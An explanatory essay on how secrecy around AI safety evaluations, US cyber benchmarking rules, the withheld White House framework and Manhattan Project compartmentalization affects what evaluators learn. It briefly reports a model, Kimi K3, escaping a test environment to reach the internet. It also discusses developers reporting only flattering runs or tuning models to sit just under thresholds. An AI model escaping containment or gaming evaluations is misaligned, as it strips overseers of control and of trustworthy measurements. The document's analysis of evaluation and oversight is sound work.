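# How Safety Evaluation Knowledge Accumulates When Results About Advanced AI Are Kept Secret

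## What is a secret evaluation, and how does knowledge normally accumulate?

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. Companies, government bodies and independent groups run these tests to judge a model's risks before its release. Some test for abilities that could do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Publishing everything about such a test might give the ability to people who would misuse it. For this reason, and for more self-interested ones, governments and companies keep many evaluations partly or wholly secret. An evaluation is secret when the public cannot see its method (including the test questions), its result, or both.

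### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could help an unskilled person break into a company's network. She writes 100 small break-in tasks, each with a hidden file that the model must retrieve. She sets a rule in advance that if the model solves 50 or more, its maker will add safeguards before releasing it. The model solves 41, so its maker releases it without adding safeguards.

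The score of 41 is uncertain. If the 100 tasks are a fair sample of all the tasks she might have written, the standard error is √(0.41 × 0.59 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. A 95 per cent range then runs from roughly 31 to 51, which just includes the threshold. More tasks would narrow that range, but the model may still be capable of more than the test showed. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do, through clearer instructions, more time to reason, software tools and repeated attempts at each task. If a second evaluator spent a month on elicitation and got 63 from the same model on the same tasks, the decision would be reversed.

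Too little effort at elicitation misses abilities the model has, while tuning too closely to the test items produces a score that means little beyond them, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a report from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science by evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. For dangerous abilities, the worrying mistake is too little effort. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour that testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. The first score is therefore best read as "at least about 41".

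### Four things to hide

Any of four parts of this evaluation could be secret, and it matters which. The test questions are the 100 tasks and their solutions. The method is the instructions, tools, number of attempts and scoring that the evaluator used. The result is the score and the logs of what the model did on each task. The decision rule is the threshold of 50 and the action taken if the score crosses it.

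If the company publishes the score but hides the method, a reader who sees 41 can't know that a better-run test would have given 63. Another team with access to the model can recover a hidden score by rerunning the test, as long as the method is published. The problem with hiding the decision rule is easier to overlook. A reader might know the score and trust it, but still be unable to tell whether 41 was comfortably safe or whether someone changed the threshold after seeing it.

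The rule also needs its own evidence, because an evaluator could measure an AI model perfectly and still compare the result with a badly set threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues for deriving misuse thresholds from expected harm, using an explicit model of how the harm would occur and how the developer releases the AI model. Expert estimates of how much an AI model would help at each stage of an attack are a key input for biological risk, and they are still missing.

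### Three sources of secrecy

Classification is secrecy imposed by law. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs most of the American system. To classify information, an authorised official must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. The order has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, which rise with the expected damage. A reader needs a clearance, which is official approval to see material at a given level, and a "need to know", which is a finding that they require the specific information for an authorised task.

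There are strong reasons to classify some evaluations. A log of a model breaking into a network can serve as instructions for doing so, and even a score may help an adversary choose which model to steal. Both are capability information, meaning anything in a result that would help someone reproduce or misuse a dangerous ability. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) accordingly classifies the government's benchmarking of AI cyber abilities.

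Officials may not classify information to hide errors or prevent embarrassment, and they must leave it unclassified when they significantly doubt the need for secrecy. Outsiders will struggle to check whether officials follow these rules because they cannot see what was withheld. Classification also complicates testing. In March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office restated in a notice to agencies that staff may not enter classified information into AI systems on networks that aren't accredited for it (ISOO, 2026). Government testers therefore cannot send a classified question to a model through its maker's ordinary web service, so someone has to set up the model on an accredited network.

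Company confidentiality rests on contracts and on a company's own choice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the reasons for it. An outside tester who can retrain a model and study its safety filters learns how to get round them, which would be useful to an adversary. Some forms of access reveal trade secrets. For example, a tester can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. A tester who works for several companies may also unintentionally pass one firm's know-how to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with non-disclosure agreements, controlled access and similar safeguards, and that the benefits of outside access might well outweigh them. They also list damage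 to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour became public. American officials are not allowed to classify information for that reason, but companies can still use non-disclosure agreements to prevent such damage.

Test sets held back from models are a different case, because secrecy makes the measurement better. Developers train models on vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and a published test can end up in that text with its answers. Suppose 30 of the 100 break-in tasks had leaked and the model reproduced their solutions. At its old success rate on the other 70, it would now score about 59 and cross the threshold with no gain in ability. Keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. Its guidance also has evaluators tune their elicitation on one set of items, typically 70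 to 80 per cent of the total, without looking at the rest until the final run. An evaluator who withholds the questions can still publish the method, the result and the rule.

### What publication does

A science ordinarily improves because people publish their work. Other researchers find errors in it, repeat it, and build on it. Newcomers learn from it, and people outside the field come to trust it or have grounds not to. This happens largely without anyone arranging it.

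People can find errors with little disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the documents in which AI companies set out how they will handle dangerous models. One company had promised elicitation that would "avoid underestimating model capabilities" and had listed its techniques, but it got half marks on that point because it gave no evidence that its efforts would match those of a real attacker. The graders could see this gap from the company's text alone, without access to any model.

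Repeating an evaluation requires detailed records, because the same model can perform differently depending on which firm's servers run it, and an evaluator can change a score by changing the instructions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore wants evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, the provider, the exact code and every setting. Without these details, nobody may be able to interpret or reproduce the logs later. Independent repetition also guards against selective reporting. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer that controls all the runs can report only the flattering ones.

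Building on earlier work is especially important here because each result is only a lower bound on what a model can do. If one team gets a score of 41 from a model and another gets 63, the model can score at least about 63, and everyone who knows both results can start from there. A third team can take the better method and try to improve on it. If the two teams can't share results, each has only its own bound, and the team with 41 has no sign that its score is too low. Evaluation knowledge accumulates largely through people learning of attempts that went better than their own.

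Newcomers need to learn about failures as well as successes. Under the Network's guidance, evaluators record the settings they tried and discarded, and why. A beginner could learn much from this record that a final score would not show. But even a full record omits some of the skill, because it is tacit knowledge that people learn by working together and is hard to write down. Publication has therefore only ever taught newcomers part of what they need.

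The government evaluators in the Network agree that transparency and repeatability give people confidence in results, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of their discussions by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Transparency is hard to maintain when openness about a method could help others replicate a worrying capability, and the summary lists what evaluators should share in such cases as an open question.

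Publication does none of the five jobs perfectly. Much published work goes unread, and many published errors survive. Some of the jobs also depend on publication more than others. A colleague with the right clearance can find a mistake in a secret report, and might repeat the test. It is much harder to see how someone who isn't allowed to read the report could come to trust it. The question for AI evaluation is which of the five jobs can still be done in secret, and what could replace publication for the rest. One branch of science has faced this question since 1943.

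### The weapons laboratories

The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) gives the history of the three laboratories that do the scientific work on American nuclear weapons. Los Alamos was founded first, in 1943. Sandia began as one of its divisions, became a separate laboratory in 1949, and designs the non-nuclear components. Livermore followed in 1952 as a second designer of the nuclear part. Throughout the Cold War, Livermore and Los Alamos, each working with its own Sandia team, competed hard for the right to design each new weapon. Weapons scientists at the laboratories must hold clearances and may see only the secret information their work requires. Harris (2021) recounts in *How nuclear information has been hidden* that many physicists on the wartime project, including Niels Bohr and Robert Oppenheimer, thought such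 secrecy contrary to the ideals of science. Even Edward Teller, who wanted more weapons, complained that secrecy held the work back.

For decades, nuclear weapons laboratories could settle an argument about a design by exploding it. The National Academies call a nuclear test "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'", and note that results sometimes differed strikingly from the best predictions. The United States stopped these tests in 1992 and has since relied on calculation, smaller experiments and expert review, in a programme called stockpile stewardship. In late 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapons testing to start "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) could not tell from officials' statements whether this meant nuclear explosions. The National Nuclear Security Administration used chemical explosive for its underground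 blast in Nevada that September (NNSA, 2026).

AI evaluators have one advantage over weapons scientists, which is that they can run their 100 tasks as often as they like. However, the tasks are only proxies for a disaster that evaluators cannot test directly.

### Information that is "born secret"

The law that protects nuclear weapons secrets could also apply directly to AI models. Ordinarily, information is open until an official acts to make it secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, like the 1954 Act that replaced it, instead restricts information by subject. The current definition of "Restricted Data", which the Energy Department's regulations (eCFR) repeat, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has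 declassified or moved to another category. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Harris quotes, observes that the original Act could therefore be read as making weapons information "born secret", whoever it comes from.

The government tested this reading in court in 1979, when it tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and no access to Restricted Data, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. He had compiled the account from interviews and public material. The government argued that the account was dangerous because it set out together concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction, but the government later dropped the case.

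A language model does something similar to what Morland did, on a far larger scale. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model which writes out instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if all the information came from public sources. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can filter its outputs, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and people can retrieve the nuclear information from them, the weights themselves might be secret. The criminal penalties require an intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that the data will be used to injure it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that companies' public warnings about nuclear risk could help a prosecutor show that they had reason to believe this.

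In practice the rule is less automatic than its nickname suggests. New information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the Energy Department's Director of Classification makes a decision, and the rules in the eCFR require the director to consider, among other things, whether the information is already widely known. Basic science is presumed unclassified. Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can classify information that private parties generate without government involvement, and they must do so in writing and with a public notice. The Federation of American Scientists calls the policy constitutionally questionable and says it was most recently used in 2001. If a developer's model produced a plausible weapon design today, that design would probably not be formally classified, but the developer would be unwise to assume it was free to publish the design.

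That uncertainty also affects the evaluation, because scoring a model's answer to a question about weapon design requires someone who knows whether the answer is right. The people who know hold clearances, and the same rules forbid them to confirm the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, because a confirmation can do more damage than the original text. Telling a developer without clearances that a model's answer is correct would reveal much the same thing, so the score itself can be secret.

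## Which AI evaluation results are secret today, and who decides?

A developer must infer from a 1954 law whether its model's score on a nuclear evaluation is secret. The US government has addressed hacking ability more directly. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to build a classified process for testing it. Officials have since withheld much that the order doesn't classify, while the British government has published results similar to those the US government now keeps secret.

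### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three departments 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The three are the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War, which is the administration's name for the Defense Department. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

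The departments must also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. Read strictly, the wording gives the director authority only over the threshold. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reads it as also covering the designation of models, which would mean that the same official sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

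Developers take part voluntarily. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and if it is, can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners". News reports often describe this period as the 30 days before release, which is a later date. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, organisations that get the model before everyone else, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Under the order, section 3 cannot be read as creating a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

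The classified process covers the questions, the method and the decision rule, which are three of the four things an evaluator can hide. The fourth, the results, is less restricted, because officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026), Ted Budd, a Republican, interpreted this as letting the NSA director decide who sees them, but the order does not specify who decides. A researcher who is refused access cannot rely on the order in court, because its final section creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

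The order covers a narrow subject and doesn't classify tests of whether a model deceives its users or would help someone make a biological weapon. It also lets companies decide what to publish about their own tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they restricted access to the cryptographic weaknesses their models had found.

The ban on licensing protects developers less than it seems to, because the government has other powers. A company deciding whether to volunteer for a 30-day review would know that the government has used them. The best account of their use is *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues, 2026), a brief from one side of a lawsuit that draws on press reports and court filings. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control office gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive. Anthropic suspended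 its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models worldwide. Mythos 5 came back first for a group of trusted partners whose names were not disclosed, and the office lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. At about the same time, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted.

### The halt at CAISI

Until June, the most visible American testing body was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department's standards institute. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar agreements. According to Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government* (2026), companies hand over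 early versions with some safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model itself can do.

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the unit. Budd's letter of 26 June is more precise, saying that CAISI was told to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. The Journal's headline gave the reason as growing national-security concerns. The government gave little detail in public, and two months later a member of Congress was still asking for the "specific justifications".

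Budd objected even though he shared the worry that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology, and he praised the NSA's expertise. He thought that open findings benefit later researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped businesses avoid them. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" and to have it work alongside the NSA.

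Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). By then CAISI had lost two leaders: Collin Burns, who started in April and lasted four days, and Chris Fall, who resigned in July after three months. Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI Action Plan told it to study these and publish the results "as appropriate". National security is a weak explanation for that omission, because a finding that a chatbot repeats the Chinese Communist Party's talking points doesn't help an attacker, and anyone can check it by asking the chatbot.

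Most of CAISI's evaluation results were almost certainly secret even before it was told to stop publishing. Press reports credit CAISI with more than 40 evaluations, but this figure almost certainly counts evaluations completed rather than reports published. Tech Newsday wrote that CAISI had "conducted" more than 40, some of them on models that companies had not yet released, and CAISI is unlikely to have published those results before the models came out. Between them, Budd and Khanna cite three publications, though there may be others: one on DeepSeek's models in September 2025, one on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and one on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

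The halt also had exceptions. In July, some weeks after the reported instruction, CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. They found that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations". The order had just classified benchmarking of this kind of ability. Because Moonshot publishes the model's weights, other people could also test it, and in August an outside researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet.

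All three of those publications concern Chinese models. Security could explain this pattern, because a score helps a thief choose a target only if the model's weights are secret, and these Chinese developers publish theirs. Officials who preferred to publicise a rival's faults would produce the same pattern. Either way, the US government has told the public more about the dangers of Kimi K3 than about those of the American models that more Americans use. It is unclear whether the June instruction still stands in December.

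### What Britain publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work to CAISI and has kept publishing about American models. Its December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, describes tests of two OpenAI models on the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Both models broke into it without help in every run they completed, which an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed to do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

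The institute also published the conditions that made the task easier. It had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. Details like this mistake tend to be left out when evaluators release only a verdict. Readers who know about it can discount the result somewhat, and other teams can avoid making the same mistake.

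Outsiders still can't repeat the test. OpenAI doesn't offer the public these models with their safeguards off, and full logs of the successful attacks would plainly be capability information. But a careful reader can learn what the models did, what it cost, what advantages they had, and how they compare with their predecessor.

If the NSA ran a similar test on the same two models, its result would reach only the people officials chose to share it with. This difference may be justified, since an intelligence agency's tests could draw on attack methods that Britain's tests do not reveal. But it is harder to argue that the fact that a model can hack must stay secret once an allied government has published it. It is also not public whether Britain will see the American results. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the British government did not respond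 when asked whether foreign governments could be trusted partners.

### The unpublished framework

The order also told officials to design the voluntary framework for dealing with developers, and they finished it by 1 August. On 4 August the White House went through it with invited companies. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies that chose to take part would know the details, so uninvited firms, Congress and outside researchers would have to guess at them.

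*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Florence and colleagues quote an unnamed White House official who made the same distinction, saying that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials were relying on having no duty to publish the framework, and the order does not impose one.

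Florence and colleagues summarise the parts of the framework that leaked to Axios. It covers closed-source models with abilities advanced enough to endanger national security, although it apparently doesn't make clear what counts as advanced or as a danger. It doesn't cover open-source models. During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, restricts its own employees' access and logs who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review together. The Next Web adds that an earlier plan included a compulsory 90-day review.

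Readers need these details to interpret a result. If a developer announces that its new model has been through government review, readers can't tell whether the reviewers tested for anything besides hacking, what score would have worried them, or whether they had any way to act on it.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks unless an exemption applies. On 7 August the group asked four agencies for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It asked for the same things about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse in which AI companies help to find and fix software flaws. As is usual, the group also asked for any parts of a record that officials could separate from the secret ones (Protect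 Democracy, 2026).

The group sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts. The text of the order does not support so strong a claim, though the events of June make it understandable. Florence and colleagues asked the court to act quickly, arguing that new models were already going through a review whose rules outsiders could not examine in time.

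The White House's science office released the first 132 pages within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing legible in them except the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. In mid-September the group narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then failed to release the key documents as agreed.

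Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the fullest account of the refusal, which is dated 30 October. The Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four agencies, found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. One record is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from nine days before the president signed the final one. The government offered this draft as its only record on legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, that name the trusted partners cleared to use a model early.

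The government withheld the framework on grounds of national security, under a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, and to protect internal deliberation. For the lists of partners, it also cited commercial confidentiality, because it had drawn them from customer lists that the companies supplied in confidence. It said it could not reasonably separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. No court ruling on these grounds had appeared by 6 November.

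The national-security claim is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. The national-security exemption protects only properly classified information, and the letter warns of "grave damage to national security" from disclosure. Perhaps the official was mistaken, or was speaking loosely about a document with some classified passages. Or someone may have classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it. Executive Order 13526 allows this, but only document by document, and the agency's head, deputy or designated senior official must take part in the work or direct it. A judge could ask which of these happened, and so learn whether the seven pages were withheld because releasing them would be dangerous or merely inconvenient.

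### What could be public

The government has a stronger case for withholding its review framework than it has made. The Next Web points out that a published framework would show a sophisticated adversary what officials check and what they overlook. Agencies routinely withhold security criteria for this reason. The Next Web also complains that the framework's critics don't address this point.

More than two dozen organisations, which Semafor described as coming from the left and the right, wrote to the president on 9 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories briefly acknowledge that there may be "legitimate reasons to withhold some portions", but they want the standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. An earlier statement by Americans for Responsible Innovation, *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret*, compared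 AI with banking, where outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation. Other critics have proposed a practical way to divide the material. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators asked the administration to explain its policy on model access in an unclassified reply, "with a classified annex if necessary".

The case for secrecy is stronger for some parts of the framework than for others. Knowing the length of the review, the exclusion of open models and the number of offices involved would not help a hostile state break into a network, and all of these details are already in the press. The list of trusted partners is more sensitive, because a spy could use it to find companies that hold a powerful model early and may be easier to rob than its developer. The sensitivity of the threshold is somewhere in between. A developer that knew the threshold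 might try to tune a model to score just below it, though this would be difficult without the questions or something close to them. The White House has also already shown the framework to leading developers, who have the most reason to game it.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions and attack logs, which the critics have not asked for. Judging by the reports so far, publishing a version of the framework that defines a covered model, sets out the review steps and identifies the responsible officials would pose little security risk. The Americans for Responsible Innovation letter also points out that withholding the framework makes small developers compete under rules that their largest rivals have read and they have not.

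### Weapons test reports

That same summer, the Pentagon adopted a much broader argument for secrecy. Congress created its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to find out whether weapons work in combat conditions before mass production. On 30 July 2026, the office took down the links to 25 years of its annual reports, none of them classified. Readers now need an access card that the Pentagon issues to its own staff and certain others, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

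According to a Federal News Network report cited by Defense News, a Pentagon official explained the decision by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI tools on the reports to build detailed profiles of the American military's weaknesses. The collection could therefore be dangerous even if each report were harmless by itself. The government made much the same argument about Morland's article in 1979.

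This argument has some merit. A patient analyst could always have read 25 reports side by side, but a language model can do it in minutes and cross-check them against thousands of other documents. However, the argument has no natural limit. It applies to any large body of open test results, including published AI evaluations, and it grows stronger as models improve. An official who accepted it fully would have to withdraw most of what the government has published about anything that can fail.

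Removing the files also did little for security. The watchdog group POGO found on 17 August that they were still open to anyone who knew their old addresses, and it posted copies. Any serious adversary had already had years to download them. POGO also thinks the removal was illegal. One statute requires the office's annual report to Congress to be unclassified and free of distribution controls, and another requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website.

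Critics were suspicious of the timing because the Defense Secretary had already ordered cuts of about 74 per cent to the office's staff and nearly 80 per cent to its budget. An analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense told Military Times that Congress would have much less information for judging new weapons. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked for an explanation by 26 August, arguing that public reports help get dangerous faults fixed. Congress had put the independent office in charge of live-fire tests in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about how the Bradley armoured vehicle had performed.

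The table gives the position in early December 2026, as far as public evidence shows it.

| Body | What it tests or reviews | What it publishes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, with other agencies | Cyber abilities of AI models | Process classified; assessments shared "as appropriate" | NSA director for the threshold; nobody named for sharing |
| White House framework | Closed AI models before release | Nothing; all 60 pages withheld | White House, unless a court orders release |
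| CAISI | American and Chinese AI models, some unreleased | A few assessments, mostly or all of Chinese models | White House since June, by press accounts |
| UK AISI | AI models, including American ones | Detailed cyber results and test conditions | British government |
| DOT&E | American weapons | Annual reports, until it removed the links in July | Pentagon, though the law requires publication |

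## What did compartmentalization do to safety in weapons work?

Most of the secrecy described so far keeps test results from the public, but weapons programmes also keep secrets from their own staff. Under compartmentalization, managers divide secret knowledge so that each person sees only the part needed for their job. The aim is to limit the damage from a spy, careless talk or a lost briefcase. If a project has ten compartments and one is exposed, the other nine stay secret.

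Compartmentalization depends on someone deciding in advance who will need each piece of information. That is usually possible for routine work, since a machinist needs the drawing of the part. It is much harder for safety, because accidents often come from combinations of things that nobody had considered together.

### Groves and Oppenheimer

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, in September 1942. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025), Groves writes that people on the project learned their own share of the work and "nothing more". According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, and only he knew about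 the whole project. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*, reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 per cent of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that its goal was an atomic weapon.

Compartments that hide a programme from its enemies also hide it from the people who are supposed to oversee it. Leaders of the atomic bomb project feared enemy spies, but they also feared that members of Congress would cut the project's funding if they heard about it. When the bomb was nearly ready, Groves could count seven members who had been officially informed. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, points out that Congress could have stopped the project if it had known about it, whereas Germany probably couldn't have.

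J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, accepted tight controls on leaks to the outside but wanted free discussion within the laboratory. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the rules he had settled on by June 1943. People could read a secret document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily, which is a looser test than need to know. Division leaders could recommend general access for anyone with the right clearance. The laboratory didn't regulate conversation but urged people to think before they spoke. Wellerstein sees these rules as an attempted compromise between the total exchange that most of the scientists wanted and what he calls Groves's "stifling compartmentalization".

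The laboratory also held a colloquium, soon weekly, where scientists heard about work outside their own speciality. Groves complained that it included too much discussion of the overall project. According to the Department of Energy, Oppenheimer defended it as good for morale, while Shapin writes that he told Groves technical progress depended on scientists talking across their specialities. He may have used whichever argument he thought would persuade Groves. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Oak Ridge and the Chicago laboratory, even though Los Alamos needed this information.

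The compromise left technicians at Los Alamos uninformed and staff at each of the project's sites largely ignorant of the other sites. Richard Feynman, a young physicist who led a group at Los Alamos, ran into both problems.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, the project separated uranium 235, the explosive kind, from the far more common uranium 238. Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that the staff there kept mismeasuring how much uranium 235 their samples contained. Los Alamos sent instructions, but the results were still wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè decided he had to go and watch them work. The Army at first refused, because its policy was to keep all Los Alamos information in one place, but Segrè insisted and eventually went.

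At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a tank of green uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified, and they said they would. When he asked whether it would explode, evidently no one there had heard before that it could.

When an atom of uranium 235 splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and if enough of the material is close together, a chain reaction starts. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium 235, so a far smaller amount is dangerous when it is dissolved in water. Each group had some of the relevant knowledge.

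| Who | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists at Los Alamos | How water increases the danger | How Oak Ridge handled and stored its uranium |
| The Army | Roughly how much uranium a bomb needs | How water increases the danger |
| Senior staff at Oak Ridge | That the plant was separating uranium | How the bomb worked or how powerful it was |
| Workers at Oak Ridge | Their own tasks | What the work was for |

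The Army had considered the risk. Its officers knew how much purified uranium a bomb would take, saw that the plant would never hold that much at once, and wrongly concluded that there was no danger. The people who could have found the mistake worked at another site and had no reason to think that anyone had assessed the risk.

Nobody was in a position to ask about it either. Workers at Oak Ridge didn't know that uranium could be dangerous in this way, so they had no reason to ask whether water made it more dangerous. A physicist at Los Alamos would have had to ask how Oak Ridge stored its solutions, which was the sort of engineering detail that Groves had put off limits. The discovery was luck, since Segrè had gone to Oak Ridge to sort out the assays and might well have stayed in New Mexico if Oak Ridge's chemists had been better at measuring uranium.

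According to Feynman, the Army first thought the visit had been a mistake because it had upset everyone at the plant. Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, one group at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely accumulate in solution, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Feynman took both sets of numbers to Tennessee, where he found that things were worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the wall.

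The remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes further apart. It was harder to decide how much to explain. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without telling them how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people couldn't follow such rules unless they understood the reasons. He added, on Oppenheimer's instructions, that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and told him to go ahead.

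The colonel's version would have dealt only with the tanks and boxes that Feynman had seen, but once the staff understood the physics, they could deal with the others too. They set up small groups to do their own calculations, and engineers designed the new plant to keep uranium from building up if any single valve got stuck. A few months later they showed Feynman the drawings. He couldn't read the symbols, so he pointed to one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck, mainly to find out whether it was a valve. The engineers traced the pipes and found that his question had revealed a real fault.

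Feynman told these stories long after the war to amuse an audience, and the dialogue is probably much neater than what people said at the time. He also talks about the plant blowing up, although the danger he describes is a chain reaction that would have killed people nearby with radiation. But the story depends on who knew about the effect of water, not on the jokes, and Feynman helped do the calculations and take them to the plant.

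### Not knowing what to ask

At Oak Ridge, the people who had the safety-relevant fact could not see the work in which it mattered, so they could not tell who needed it. The people who needed it did not know there was anything to ask. More helpful security officers would not have solved this, because nobody could have made a request for them to approve.

Groves had given people a way round the hierarchy. Anyone who thought something would delay the bomb by even a day had a duty to telephone him directly. This was a good rule for problems people could recognise, but it was useless to a man wheeling a tank of green water that looked ordinary to him. Groves seems to have understood this difficulty in his own field. He read security files himself instead of relying on a security officer's conclusions, because an officer would not understand the significance of much of the project.

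In principle, the person at the top can match facts to the people who need them. Groves was the only one who knew about the whole project, but he was a general, and he could know what each site did without knowing how slow neutrons behave in water. Probably no one could know enough about every part of a large technical project to make all the matches. Shapin notes that even American physicists who had worked on the bomb first learned much of what had gone on outside their own speciality from the Smyth Report, the official history of the project that the government published after Hiroshima.

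Feynman's other case concerns ordinary mistakes and slow work. The Army had sent young technicians to Los Alamos to run calculations on punched-card machines without telling them what the numbers meant. They completed three problems in nine months. Feynman took over the group, and Oppenheimer got permission from the security staff for him to give the technicians a lecture on what they were doing. They then completed nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate.

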